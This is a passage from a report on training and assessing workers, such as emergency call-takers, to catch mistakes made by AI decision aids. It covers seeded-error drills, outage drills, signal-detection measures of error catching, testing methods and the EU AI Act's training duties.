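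Chen and colleagues have got further, though with a different aim. Their system, PACE, uses AI to choose which practice calls a trainee should take next. It does not teach trainees to work with an AI aid. PACE addresses a shortage of trainer time. Reviewing one simulated call takes a trainer 11.58 minutes on average, so a trainer with 12 trainees, each taking 36 calls a day, would need over 83 hours to review one day's calls.

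PACE keeps a running estimate of how well the trainee has mastered each of the 1,053 items. A success after a hint from the caller counts for half as much as an unprompted one, and a misconception counts for three times as much as a slip. Good performance on one skill also raises the estimate for similar ones. Between sessions, the estimates fall according to a forgetting curve:

mastery after a gap = mastery before × (1 + *κt*)^(−*ψ*)

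Here *t* is the time since the trainee last practised the skill, *κ* sets the timescale, and *ψ* is the trainee's rate of forgetting. If two trainees have both reached 0.95 and then don't practise until *κt* equals 1, the one with a *ψ* of 0.15 drops to about 0.86, just above PACE's mastery threshold of 0.85, while the one with a *ψ* of 0.45 drops to about 0.70 and needs to practise again. PACE then picks the calls with the largest expected gains, along with some less certain choices that provide more information about the trainee.

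In tests, fast learners trained with PACE reached competence in about 22 sessions, compared with nearly 28 under the best rival system. However, all 40 trainees were simulated by AI models. The researchers had assigned each one a rate of learning and a rate of forgetting, which are the quantities PACE estimates, so the test suited the system. Real trainees may learn less predictably.

PACE's decisions also matched those of human trainers on 881 of 923 real training records. This shows that it can imitate experienced trainers, but not that its choices or theirs are the best. A trainer who receives a recommendation in 34 seconds is also using an automated aid, and faces the same temptation to approve it without reading it.

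### A programme for the call centre

The constructed programme takes 24 hours, split into six four-hour sessions. Trainees work in groups of six and take the same calls at separate desks, so that one debriefing serves all of them. Twelve of the calls contain a seeded error, a mistake the trainers planted in the aid's output.

| Session | Calls | Seeded errors | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided work | 16 | None | Every call with the aid switched off |
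| 2. The aid's limits | 10 | One missed change, one priority too low | An explanation, an hour of trying to break the aid, then first practice |
| 3. Mixed failures | 20 | One missed change, one priority too low, one too high, one wrong address | Different incidents and errors in mixed order |
| 4. Outage drill | 12 | None, but the aid freezes, goes down and comes back slow | A table-top discussion, then calls on paper |
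| 5. High load | 30 | One missed change, one priority too low, one wrong address | Two one-hour blocks, the second faster and more distressing |
| 6. Unfamiliar failures | 16 | Three kinds that trainees have not met | Calls with no hint of what might go wrong |

A typical American course for call-takers lasts six to eight weeks and includes more than 200 simulated calls. These sessions would come near the end and supply about half of the calls. New recruits would take the first hundred or so without the aid, because someone who has never learned to triage a call has little basis for checking the aid. Session 1 tests whether they can triage unaided, and anyone who can't returns to ordinary practice before using the aid.

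**Number and kind of errors.** In sessions 2 and 3 the aid is wrong on one call in five, the same proportion as in the Berlin experiment that reduced missed alarms. At this rate trainees meet each kind of failure, but would lower their scores by distrusting everything. Missed changes appear in three sessions because they rank highest and give no cue. Before accepting the aid's entry, trainees say aloud the address they heard and the fact that decides the priority. After each call they learn whether they were right, including when they rejected good advice.

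The outage drill starts with a 45-minute table-top discussion that includes a supervisor and a dispatcher. The group settles who declares an outage, where the paper cards are, and how a handwritten call reaches the dispatcher. The aid then works normally for four calls. During the fifth, it freezes with its last suggestion still on the screen, which tests whether trainees notice that the advice is no longer changing. They take the next four calls on paper. For the last three, the aid is working again but its suggestions arrive half a minute late, so trainees must decide whether to wait for them. Finally, they enter the paper calls into the system.

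The high-load session begins with 20 minutes on how stress affects attention and on a short breathing exercise. The trainer tells trainees to deal with any immediate danger to the caller before using the exercise, since some pilots in the Dutch study began a calming routine while their aircraft was still out of control. Trainees then take 12 calls in the first hour and 18 in the second. In the second hour, callers are more distressed and a respected colleague scores the trainees' work. The aid makes only one error in the first hour, because trainees need some experience of long stretches in which it is right. People watching the simulated gauges became worse at it after about 20 minutes of doing other tasks.

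The unfamiliar failures occur in separate calls. In one, the aid carries over a detail from the previous caller. In another, it mistranslates what a caller says, and in a third, it marks a new emergency as a duplicate of one nearby. Someone outside the design team should write at least two of these calls, because the people who planned the first five sessions are likely to think of similar problems again.

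### Plan the refreshers and the changes

The first refresher comes after a month and lasts an hour, with five calls and one missed change. Two-hour sessions follow at three, six and nine months. The sessions at three and nine months are outage drills, because workers get no practice in working without the aid on ordinary shifts. The six-month session covers mixed errors. The year ends with a four-hour high-load session.

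This adds up to 11 hours. For pilots, ICAO assumes 16 hours a year in the simulator, and EASA requires at least 12. The one-month session is a precaution in case the benefit of failure practice fades quickly, and the three-month gap is a first guess to adjust once the centre has its own scores.

A new version of the model may make training necessary at any time. The centre could keep 200 recorded calls with agreed answers and run them through both the old and new versions before switching. If the new version makes a new kind of mistake, call-takers would get a short briefing and a few practice calls that contain it. They should also be told which failures no longer occur, so that they don't waste effort guarding against them. Call-takers could also take part in decisions about retraining, as Wood suggests for operators, since they will know which errors cause the most trouble.

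Such a test catches only fairly common errors. If a mistake never appears in *n* calls, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 200 calls that limit is 1.5%, so a centre that takes 1,000 calls a day could pass the test and still see the mistake up to 15 times a day. Call-takers therefore need an easy way to report odd behaviour by the AI system. ICAO considers reporting systems most effective when they are confidential and do not lead to punishment.

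### Preparing for failures nobody has imagined

The hardest problem is that designers can only write scenarios about failures that somebody has thought of. ICAO accepts that nobody can foresee every accident, and that the next one may be completely unexpected. It argues that a pilot who has mastered a limited number of competencies should be able to manage situations she has not specifically trained for. On this view, scenarios are only a way to develop those competencies.

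The experiments support a weaker version of that claim. Varied practice helped pilots handle a new combination of familiar faults, but it did not clearly help them with an unrelated problem. General competence in "problem-solving" may therefore consist partly of knowing how particular problems behave.

A designer who cannot foresee every cause of failure can still plan for the effects. A triage aid might fail for many reasons, but the call-taker can experience far fewer effects. The aid may give no output or give it late, its output may be wrong, incomplete or about another caller, or it may do something that nobody requested. Practice with each of these should help even when the cause is new, provided that skill carries over between failures that look alike to the worker. Airlines make the same assumption about their groups of malfunctions, and it should be tested directly.

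Wood, comparing AI systems with dogs, notes that networked systems can all make the same mistake at once, whereas one confused dog affects only its own handler. If every aid in the room starts to misread the same kind of call, a call-taker who checks her neighbour's screen will be falsely reassured. At least one exercise should therefore give the whole group the same wrong advice, to teach people that agreement between two copies of a system is not independent confirmation.

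Workers also need something safe to do when they can't tell what is wrong. The call centre could teach them a default, which is to ignore the aid, ask the opening questions from the paper card, and choose the higher of two possible priorities. Like lowering an aircraft's nose when a stall alarm may be false, this usually does little harm and gives them time to think. It does more harm if everyone does it in a busy hour, because calls needlessly marked urgent tie up ambulances that other callers need. A supervisor should therefore be told each time someone uses the default, both to keep count and because several uses in one hour may be the first sign of a new failure.

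In session 6, trainers should give trainees credit for handling the call safely, even if they never work out what the aid did. This is because the pilots who had varied practice landed more reliably, even though they were not clearly quicker to identify the faults.

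## How can an employer tell whether the training has worked?

The call centre's programme has worked if, months later, call-takers catch more of the aid's mistakes than they would have without the training and still accept its good advice. Asking trainees whether they liked the course, quizzing them, or asking how far they trust the system is easier, but doesn't measure whether they catch mistakes.

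### What surveys and quizzes miss

Trainees' satisfaction is poor evidence that training has worked. The emergency doctors in Chicago called their mental skills training very relevant, although it had no detectable effect on their stress. Trainees' confidence is poor evidence too, since most programmers who missed an AI agent's hidden defects felt sure of their code. Even so, AI literacy is usually measured by self-ratings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance.

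People also may not act on the trust they report. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study of 17 US Army aviators who did four tasks at once in a flight simulation. They could switch on automation for any task, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. They answered a questionnaire about trust in technology beforehand and another about this system after each of four five-minute trials.

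Aviators who reported more trust in technology generally on one questionnaire also reported more trust in this system on another, but neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on (all p > .48). The aviators were more likely to switch it on unprompted for tracking a target and managing resources than for the other two tasks, and more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

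With only 17 aviators, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust in the automation and use of it. Even a strong link would not show that the aviators used the automation at the right times. They used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

Knowledge tests are more objective, but they can test the wrong knowledge. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the AI modules of a US Navy robotics course. The 13 trainees in the second intake took a quiz before and after each module, and a general AI literacy test before and after the whole course. Their quiz scores rose significantly (p = 0.0002), but their AI literacy scores did not (p = 0.28). Each quiz used the same questions both times, which may explain part of the gain.

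Participants later did practical tasks in a competition. They also answered multiple-choice questions about naval scenarios, such as how vague maintenance reports would affect a model that predicts landing-gear failures. The table gives the correlation between each written test and each practical task for the ten people with complete results. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

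| Practical task | AI literacy test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and organising images to train a model | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Explaining their choices and difficulties | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Scores on the scenario questions correlated better with performance on two of the three tasks. But with ten people, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The tasks concerned preparing data and training models, so the results are little help in predicting who would catch wrong advice. The study gives some reason to ask about decisions at work instead of definitions. General tests also go out of date quickly. Bogart and colleagues, for example, dropped the assumption in the first intake's test that people could recognise an AI system by its failure to understand irony, because it was out of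 date.

Auditors who check whether people can oversee an AI system have a similar choice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with trials of whether overseers detect errors and override them. A checklist might ask whether an overseer has been told about her tendency to trust AI too much, but she can truthfully answer yes and still follow the next wrong recommendation.

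Trials cost far more than checklists, and their results may not apply in another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result. For dangerous work, waiting for an unclear result seems too late, because a fully ticked checklist will look clear even if no one can catch an error.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

An employer running a trial has to measure two rates. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of the aid's wrong advice that a worker overrides. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct advice that the worker overrides. Training should raise *h* without raising *f*.

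Signal detection theory, which describes how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The formula is:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(2%) is −2.05. Someone who overrides right and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of 0, however suspicious she is.

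Suppose two trainees, Amira and Ben, each check 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Catch rate *h* | False-override rate *f* | *d′* | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben | 70% | 6.3% | 2.05 | 14 | 62 |

Ben catches four more errors than Amira but rejects 42 more correct outputs. He is more suspicious than she is, but no better at telling good advice from bad. If Amira's scores changed to Ben's after a course, the course would have taught her only to object more often, and a simple instruction might have done the same for less money. If she instead reached a catch rate of 70% and kept her false-override rate at 2%, her *d′* would rise to 2.58. Ben's approach may still suit a job in which a missed error would do serious harm, so an employer should look at *h* and *f* as well as *d′*.

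People can also have a high catch rate but be very poor at telling right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice, a better catch rate than Ben's, but also 66% of its right advice. These averages give a *d′* of only about 0.43. A test containing only wrong advice would have made these people look excellent, because it would not have measured how often they rejected right advice.

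Overall accuracy can also hide changes in how people make decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had AI support that was right 70% of the time. People who received the AI's recommendations were about as accurate as those who worked alone, and no better or worse at telling real themes from false ones. But they needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones but just as prone to this shift.

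The formula for *d′* assumes that right and wrong advice produce equally wide bell curves of evidence in the worker's mind, which may not be true. *d′* also can't be calculated when a worker catches every error, because *z*(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half to the number caught and one to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The employer should also score different kinds of error separately, because an average could hide that a worker rejects wrong addresses but never notices a missing alert.

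Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of whether people rely on AI when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported over-reliance. Twenty used lay people, so these measures have had little testing on specialists.

In 20 of the studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which makes two further measures possible. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. These measures help separate skill at judging advice from skill at the task. But as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether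 the person relied on the AI.

Asking workers for their own answer first also changes the work. A pharmacist who has to write down a dose before seeing the aid's suggestion may think harder than she does on a normal shift. An employer could use this format for some test cases, to find out whether poor results come from weak job knowledge. The rest could be presented as the software normally would.

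### How many errors does a test need?

Suppose an employer wants to be 95% confident that a worker misses fewer than 5% of an AI system's errors. If she missed 5%, her chance of catching *n* errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so she would have to catch 59 errors without missing one.

The main reason for using seeded errors is that errors turn up slowly in ordinary work. An aid that is wrong 2% of the time produces 59 errors in about 2,950 cases, and somebody would have to check every case to find them.

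Even with seeded errors, the standard is hard to meet. A worker who misses only 2% of errors would have about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. If the employer allowed one miss, the test would need 93 errors. A short test is much less informative. If a trainee catches six of the 12 errors in the call centre's programme, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

A course is easier to judge than a person, because the employer can combine everyone's results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the employer needs about 93 seeded errors in a trained group and 93 in an untrained one. Eight people per group with 12 errors each would be just enough if every answer were independent. But some people are better than others at catching errors, so one person's answers tend to be alike. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each person's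 answers would roughly double the number of people needed.

### Choosing errors that resemble the real ones

A catch rate depends on which errors the tester plants. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes an earlier test in which error-finding software flagged between 0% and 82% of planted errors, depending on their type. The paper recommends basing planted errors on a list of known errors and how common each one is.

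*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports similar difficulties in a test of AI reviewers on ten research papers with 100 planted errors. All the systems struggled with omissions, and every system missed the same seven errors. The paper acknowledges that planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make. A tester who finds it easier to insert a false statement than to remove a true one could plant too few omissions and make the test too easy.

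The best source of test material is the tool's past mistakes. Reported mistakes leave out those that nobody noticed, so an expert should also check a random sample of outputs in full. A hospital might have a doctor compare 300 AI-drafted notes with recordings of the consultations, then build the test from every discrepancy she finds.

The share of cases that contain an error also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

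This also happens to specialists at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers inserted known cancer cases into the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, raising the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The practice missed a larger share of these cancers than six of its radiologists did in a laboratory session where cancer was common.

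A test session in which one output in five is wrong will probably overstate the share of errors people catch at work. It can still show whether trained workers do better than untrained ones, if both take the same test.

### Watching how people work

Catch rates show only that a worker missed an error. To find out why, an employer needs process measures, which record what people do before they decide. The Berlin study, for example, counted how many of the necessary readings students opened. Software can often log whether a worker opened the source document, how long she spent before approving an output, and how quickly she switched to the fallback after an outage began.

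These records are most useful for spotting poor checking. A claims handler who approves three-page summaries after four seconds is not reading them, but one who waits four minutes may not be reading them either. Workers can also easily fake clicks once they know they are being judged on them. An employer should therefore use the records to decide what to teach next and judge the course by its effect on *h* and *f*.

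Process measures can also show that something other than the training is at fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the things that stop people from noticing signs of trouble. If most trained workers never open the evidence because it is six clicks away, another course is unlikely to help.

Some competencies, such as telling a colleague clearly what has gone wrong, have to be assessed by a human observer. Observers differ in how strict they are, and one observer's strictness can change over time. At least two people should score the same recordings separately, without knowing who has had the training or whether a recording was made before or after it. Otherwise, scores may rise only because the observers want the course to succeed.

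A good average can also hide a dangerous mistake. Peh and colleagues cite results from a medical school where many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. The call centre should similarly set a few actions, such as confirming the address, that no trainee may omit, however well she does otherwise.

### Tests in which AI is allowed

In a work-sample test, the candidate does a realistic piece of the job. If the job involves AI, it makes sense to allow AI in the test, but the AI may then pass the test for the candidate. Peh and colleagues define the "AI floor" as the success rate of the best effortless strategy, such as pasting in the question and sending back the reply.

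If *c* is the floor, meaning the chance of passing by just pasting the task into an AI system, and *F* is the share of candidates who can do the human part of the task, the share who pass is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*. For example, if pasting works half the time and 40% of candidates have the skill, 50% + 50% × 40% = 70% will pass, and nearly half of them will lack the skill. A test with a floor of one half also needs three times as many questions as a test with no floor to measure people of middling ability equally precisely.

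Using harder material in a seeded-error test may not lower the score a candidate can get by relying on AI. In simulated runs, a current commercial model noticed conflicting figures in all ten attempts. It also corrected every error in a draft when it had the source document. The test may therefore measure whether candidates think to ask a second AI system to check the first. That habit is useful if they can do the same at work, but an employer who wants to know whether candidates can check a draft themselves has to test them without AI.

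An employer can estimate the floor in advance by giving the task to the AI repeatedly. Five failures in a row show only that the AI's success rate is probably below 45%. It takes 59 failures in a row to show that the rate is probably below 5%. The employer needs to repeat these runs whenever the model changes.

Peh and colleagues also recommend locking the finished work, turning off the AI and asking candidates what their own work says. A contract reviewer might be asked what notice period her summary gives. If the summary is wrong but she describes it accurately, she gets credit for knowing what she sent and loses marks for the error in another part of the assessment. They advise against rewarding speed, because the fastest candidates are likely to be those who send the AI's answer unread.

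Under the marking rules of one test now in development, only one of 155 simulated candidates who merely copied the AI's answer passed. However, all the evidence comes from simulated candidates and one AI model, and the researchers work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product. The results suggest that such a test can screen out people who only copy, but they don't yet show that people who pass do better at work. Performance on one task also only weakly predicts performance on another, so doing well on a single exercise is weak evidence of general skill.

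### New problems and later months

A test at the end of a course shows what people have just practised. To measure transfer, the employer should include a kind of error that the course did not cover. If the catch rate rises from 50% to 75% for practised errors but only from 50% to 53% for a new kind, the trainees have learned to spot particular mistakes, which is valuable as long as the tool keeps making them. The benefits in the Berlin experiments were narrow, so an employer should expect a similar result.

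To measure retention, the employer should test staff again after three or six months, before any refresher, so that the results don't reflect the refresher instead. The employer also needs two versions of the test so that people can't answer from memory. Half the staff should take version A first and half version B, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like learning. Both versions should use recorded outputs, because an update to a live system between tests could make staff appear to have improved or declined.

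The employer also needs a comparison group, because people learn from experience and from the tests. The call centre could draw lots to decide which half of its staff takes the course now and which half takes it in six months. Everyone would take a test at the start, after a month and again just before the second half begins the course. Trainers should not reveal the answers until after the last test, since feedback on missed errors also trains people. However, they should tell a worker sooner about any mistake that would endanger someone if she repeated it on her next shift.

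Counts of real incidents are a useful addition, but they can mislead. Serious incidents are usually too rare to compare over a few months, and reports of AI errors may increase after a good course because workers notice more of them.

### Planting errors in live work

People know they are being watched during a test. Planting errors in their daily work shows how they perform the rest of the time. Airports have long used this method. Their software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The software added an image to 2.9% of bags.

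The officers' scores on projected items predicted how well they found real prohibited items that testers tried to carry through security. An officer whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Such scores are therefore better for comparing people than for estimating how many real threats get through.

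Scores needed about 100 events per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. That is enough for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching those levels took 214 and 481 events on average. A dozen seeded errors are therefore too few to justify a decision about anyone's pay or job.

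Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from familiarity with the images. The system also kept no usable record of false alarms, so an officer like Ben would have looked better than one like Amira.

The greatest danger of planting errors is that one will go unnoticed and hurt somebody. At the airport, the software alerts officers as soon as they spot a projected item, and they then examine the bag again without it in case the bag also contains a real weapon.

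Office software would need a similar safeguard. Adding an invented case is safer than putting an error into a real one. The payment system can cancel an invented invoice that a clerk approves, whereas a false dose in a real patient's record might reach the patient before anyone removes it. The employer can also include invented cases that are correct, in order to measure *f*. An employer cannot safely plant errors where a worker has to act within seconds, as on a live emergency call, and should use recorded calls instead.

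Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. They should agree with the employer in advance on who will see the scores and what the scores are for. Secret testing would damage trust if staff found out. It could also be dangerous, because a worker who suspects that odd outputs are tests may not report a real failure. The employer should therefore require the same response to every suspicious case and tell the worker straight afterwards whether it was planted. A supervisor should be able to stop the tests during an outage or an unusually busy shift.

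Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. Suppose a clerk handles 50 cases a day with an aid that is wrong 2% of the time, and the employer plants one more error a day. She will meet 59 planted errors in about twelve weeks, but she will also see about twice as many errors as before. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so her catch rate may fall again when the employer stops planting them.

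## Who has to provide the training, and who pays for it?

Failure practice, outage drills and repeat tests take staff away from their ordinary work, so employers may prefer to skip them. In the European Union, two articles of the AI Act limit their freedom to do so. Article 4 covers almost every organisation that makes AI systems or uses them at work, while Article 26(2) requires more, but only of employers who use systems that the law classes as high-risk.

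### What EU law requires

Article 4, which took effect on 2 February 2025, originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought a new version into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates AI for them, such as contractors. They must consider what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

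An employer who does nothing still breaks the law. But because the article sets no hours, syllabus or test, a short online course is probably enough to comply, even if it leaves staff no better at catching errors. The older version was not much stricter on this. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* explained that its AI Office would not impose strict requirements on programme content.

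Article 26(2) requires employers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer therefore has to train the overseers or find people who are already trained. The Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use, so this article would cover the call centre's triage aid if the centre were in Europe. Article 9 also requires the supplier to include training for the buyer, where appropriate, in its measures to reduce risk.

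The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026:

| Duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | All AI systems | 2 February 2025, in its present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Assign trained overseers (Article 26(2)) | Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and emergency-call triage | 2 December 2027 |
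| Assign trained overseers | Products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Assign trained overseers | Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Assign trained overseers | Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row could exempt many employers. The exception depends on when the supplier first sold that type and model, not on when the employer bought a copy. A company that starts using a hiring tool in 2029 may have no duty under Article 26(2) if the tool first went on sale in 2026 and its design has not changed significantly. The effect will depend on which software updates count as significant changes.

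Machinery is another gap. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift driver trained to use a truck whose AI should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise him, and the truck keeps moving. The 2026 regulation removed such machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent safeguards into the separate machinery law by August 2028, but the list of articles it must carry over omits Article 26.

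The driver's employer still has duties under older law. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers to give workers safety training when they introduce new equipment or technology. The training must take place during working hours and at no cost to the workers. Under a 2019 directive on working conditions, any training that the law obliges an employer to provide must also be free and count as working time.

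### The dispute over Article 4

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove the Article 4 duty from companies. Governments and the Commission would instead have had to encourage companies to train their staff. The Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials, argued that the duty was vague but still exposed companies to fines. It added that existing training would continue because companies would still be encouraged to provide it.

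The cost estimate behind the proposal comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the AI Act early, and received 44 responses. About 54% of those who answered the question said that uncertainty about Article 4 had added to their costs, even though they were already training staff. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and about 17% put it between €10,000 and €50,000.

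Large companies were overrepresented, so the Commission assumed a much lower average of up to €1,000 per company. It multiplied this by the roughly 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees that used AI, which gave a saving of up to €222.75 million a year. That was more than half of the maximum saving it expected from all its changes to the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission did no separate impact assessment.

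The estimate is therefore a guess multiplied by a reasonably solid number. The Commission also stated that the duty was failing to achieve its objective, but the survey covered costs and difficulties and did not test whether people had learned anything. It took place in September 2025, less than eight months after the duty began and almost a year before authorities were due to start enforcing it.

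Germany's main employers' confederation, the BDA, wanted to go further and delete Article 4. Its *AI at work* (2026) argued that businesses already teach staff to use their tools safely, partly because other laws require it and partly because it is in their own interest. It also pointed out that Article 26 would still apply to high-risk systems.

Europe's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They recommended that the organisations that develop and use AI keep the duty, and that any government help supplement it. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* objected that workers and unions would lose a legal basis for demanding training. A European doctors' organisation also wanted to keep the original duty, according to Niestadt.

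IndustriAll Europe reported that Parliament's version kept a duty on companies to promote AI literacy, and the final law did too. The European Parliament and Council of the EU accepted that the old wording did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. They also gave the Commission the new task of publishing practical examples of how to comply. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the result as a pragmatic adjustment, but it offers AI courses and so has an interest in companies having to provide them.

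The compromise seems reasonable, but it will do little by itself to prepare people for adverse conditions. The doctors in Pakistan took a 20-hour course, which is more than most employers are likely to offer under Article 4, and it did not protect them from planted errors. Article 4 matters mainly for workers whose systems are not high-risk, such as people who review AI summaries of contracts, because nothing else in the AI Act requires anyone to train them.

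National authorities are responsible for enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Before the wording changed, the National Law Review reported that penalties would depend on national law and that people harmed by a breach could already bring private claims. Such claims are now probably harder to win, because an employer can argue that it took some measures and was not required to guarantee the result.

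### Industries that prescribe the training

Airlines and nuclear plants have much less freedom. After a regional airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to require better training in stalls and upsets. Since March 2019, the resulting rule, section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations, has required airline pilots to practise specific events with an instructor in an advanced simulator. These include recovering from a full stall, recovering from an upset, and flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading, as the crew of flight 447 had to.

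European rules require trainee commercial pilots to take an advanced course in upsets, with at least five hours of theory and three hours of flying in a real aeroplane. EASA's guidance to airlines also includes surprise and startle as crew training topics.

Section 55.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires American nuclear operators to requalify continually, in training cycles of no more than two years. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle. They must also practise listed events, some annually and the rest every two years, including a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators who fail can be required to retrain and show evidence that they have done so.

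Unlike Article 4, these rules specify which failures people have to practise handling, require practice as well as explanation, and require a test for each person. These differences matter for results, but compulsory lists can also lead to the box-ticking that ICAO criticised in older airline programmes. A fixed list is easier to justify for a reactor that will run for decades than for an AI model that its supplier may replace within months.

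Regulators can also more easily prescribe which failures training must cover in these industries because they have few employers, standard equipment and workers who need a licence. A regulator could write a similar list for emergency call-takers or radiologists, but not for everyone who uses a chatbot at work.

### The voluntary approach in the United States

No general federal law requires American employers to train workers who use AI. The Department of Labor's AI literacy framework is voluntary, and the government has otherwise relied mostly on encouragement and funding. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended tax guidance that would let employers pay for AI training without adding to their workers' taxable income. A month later, the Department of Labor encouraged states to spend federal workforce grants on AI literacy.

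The US government has set stricter rules for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to ensure that people who operate "high-impact" AI have adequate training. AI is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, so the duty resembles Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act.

A voluntary approach lets employers change a course as soon as the software changes, without waiting for a new rule. But employers with the least reason to train workers can choose not to. How serious this problem is depends on how many employers would provide training without being required to.

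### Why employers may train too little

If a skill is equally useful to many employers, a trained worker can take it to a rival for higher pay, and the company that paid for the training loses its investment. The economist Gary Becker therefore argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that workers in a competitive labour market would pay for such general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later showed that employers may also pay when workers can't easily move, or when training raises workers' output by more than their wages.

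Another problem with reliability training is that the employer pays for it but gets only part of the benefit. When a worker misses an AI system's error, the person who suffers is often a patient, a customer or a job applicant.

The 24-hour programme for the call centre would initially cost about €1,120 per trainee, more than the €1,000 the Commission assumed for a whole company. This estimate uses the Commission's approximate labour cost of €40 an hour for information-services staff. It includes €960 for the trainee's time and €160 for a share of a trainer who teaches six people. The 11 hours of refreshers cost another €440 in the trainee's time each following year. These figures exclude the cost of designing the scenarios and covering the trainees' shifts.

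Suppose a private ambulance company considers buying the initial course for its call-takers. For each person trained, the course prevents errors that would cost the company €200 a year and patients €400. The benefit lasts three years, but a quarter of the staff leave each year, so the company gets an average of 1 + 0.75 + 0.56, or about 2.3, years of benefit from each trainee.

| | Benefit over three years | Gain after paying €1,120 |
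|---|---|---|
| To the company alone | About €460 | A loss of about €660 |
| To the company and its patients together | About €1,390 | About €270 |

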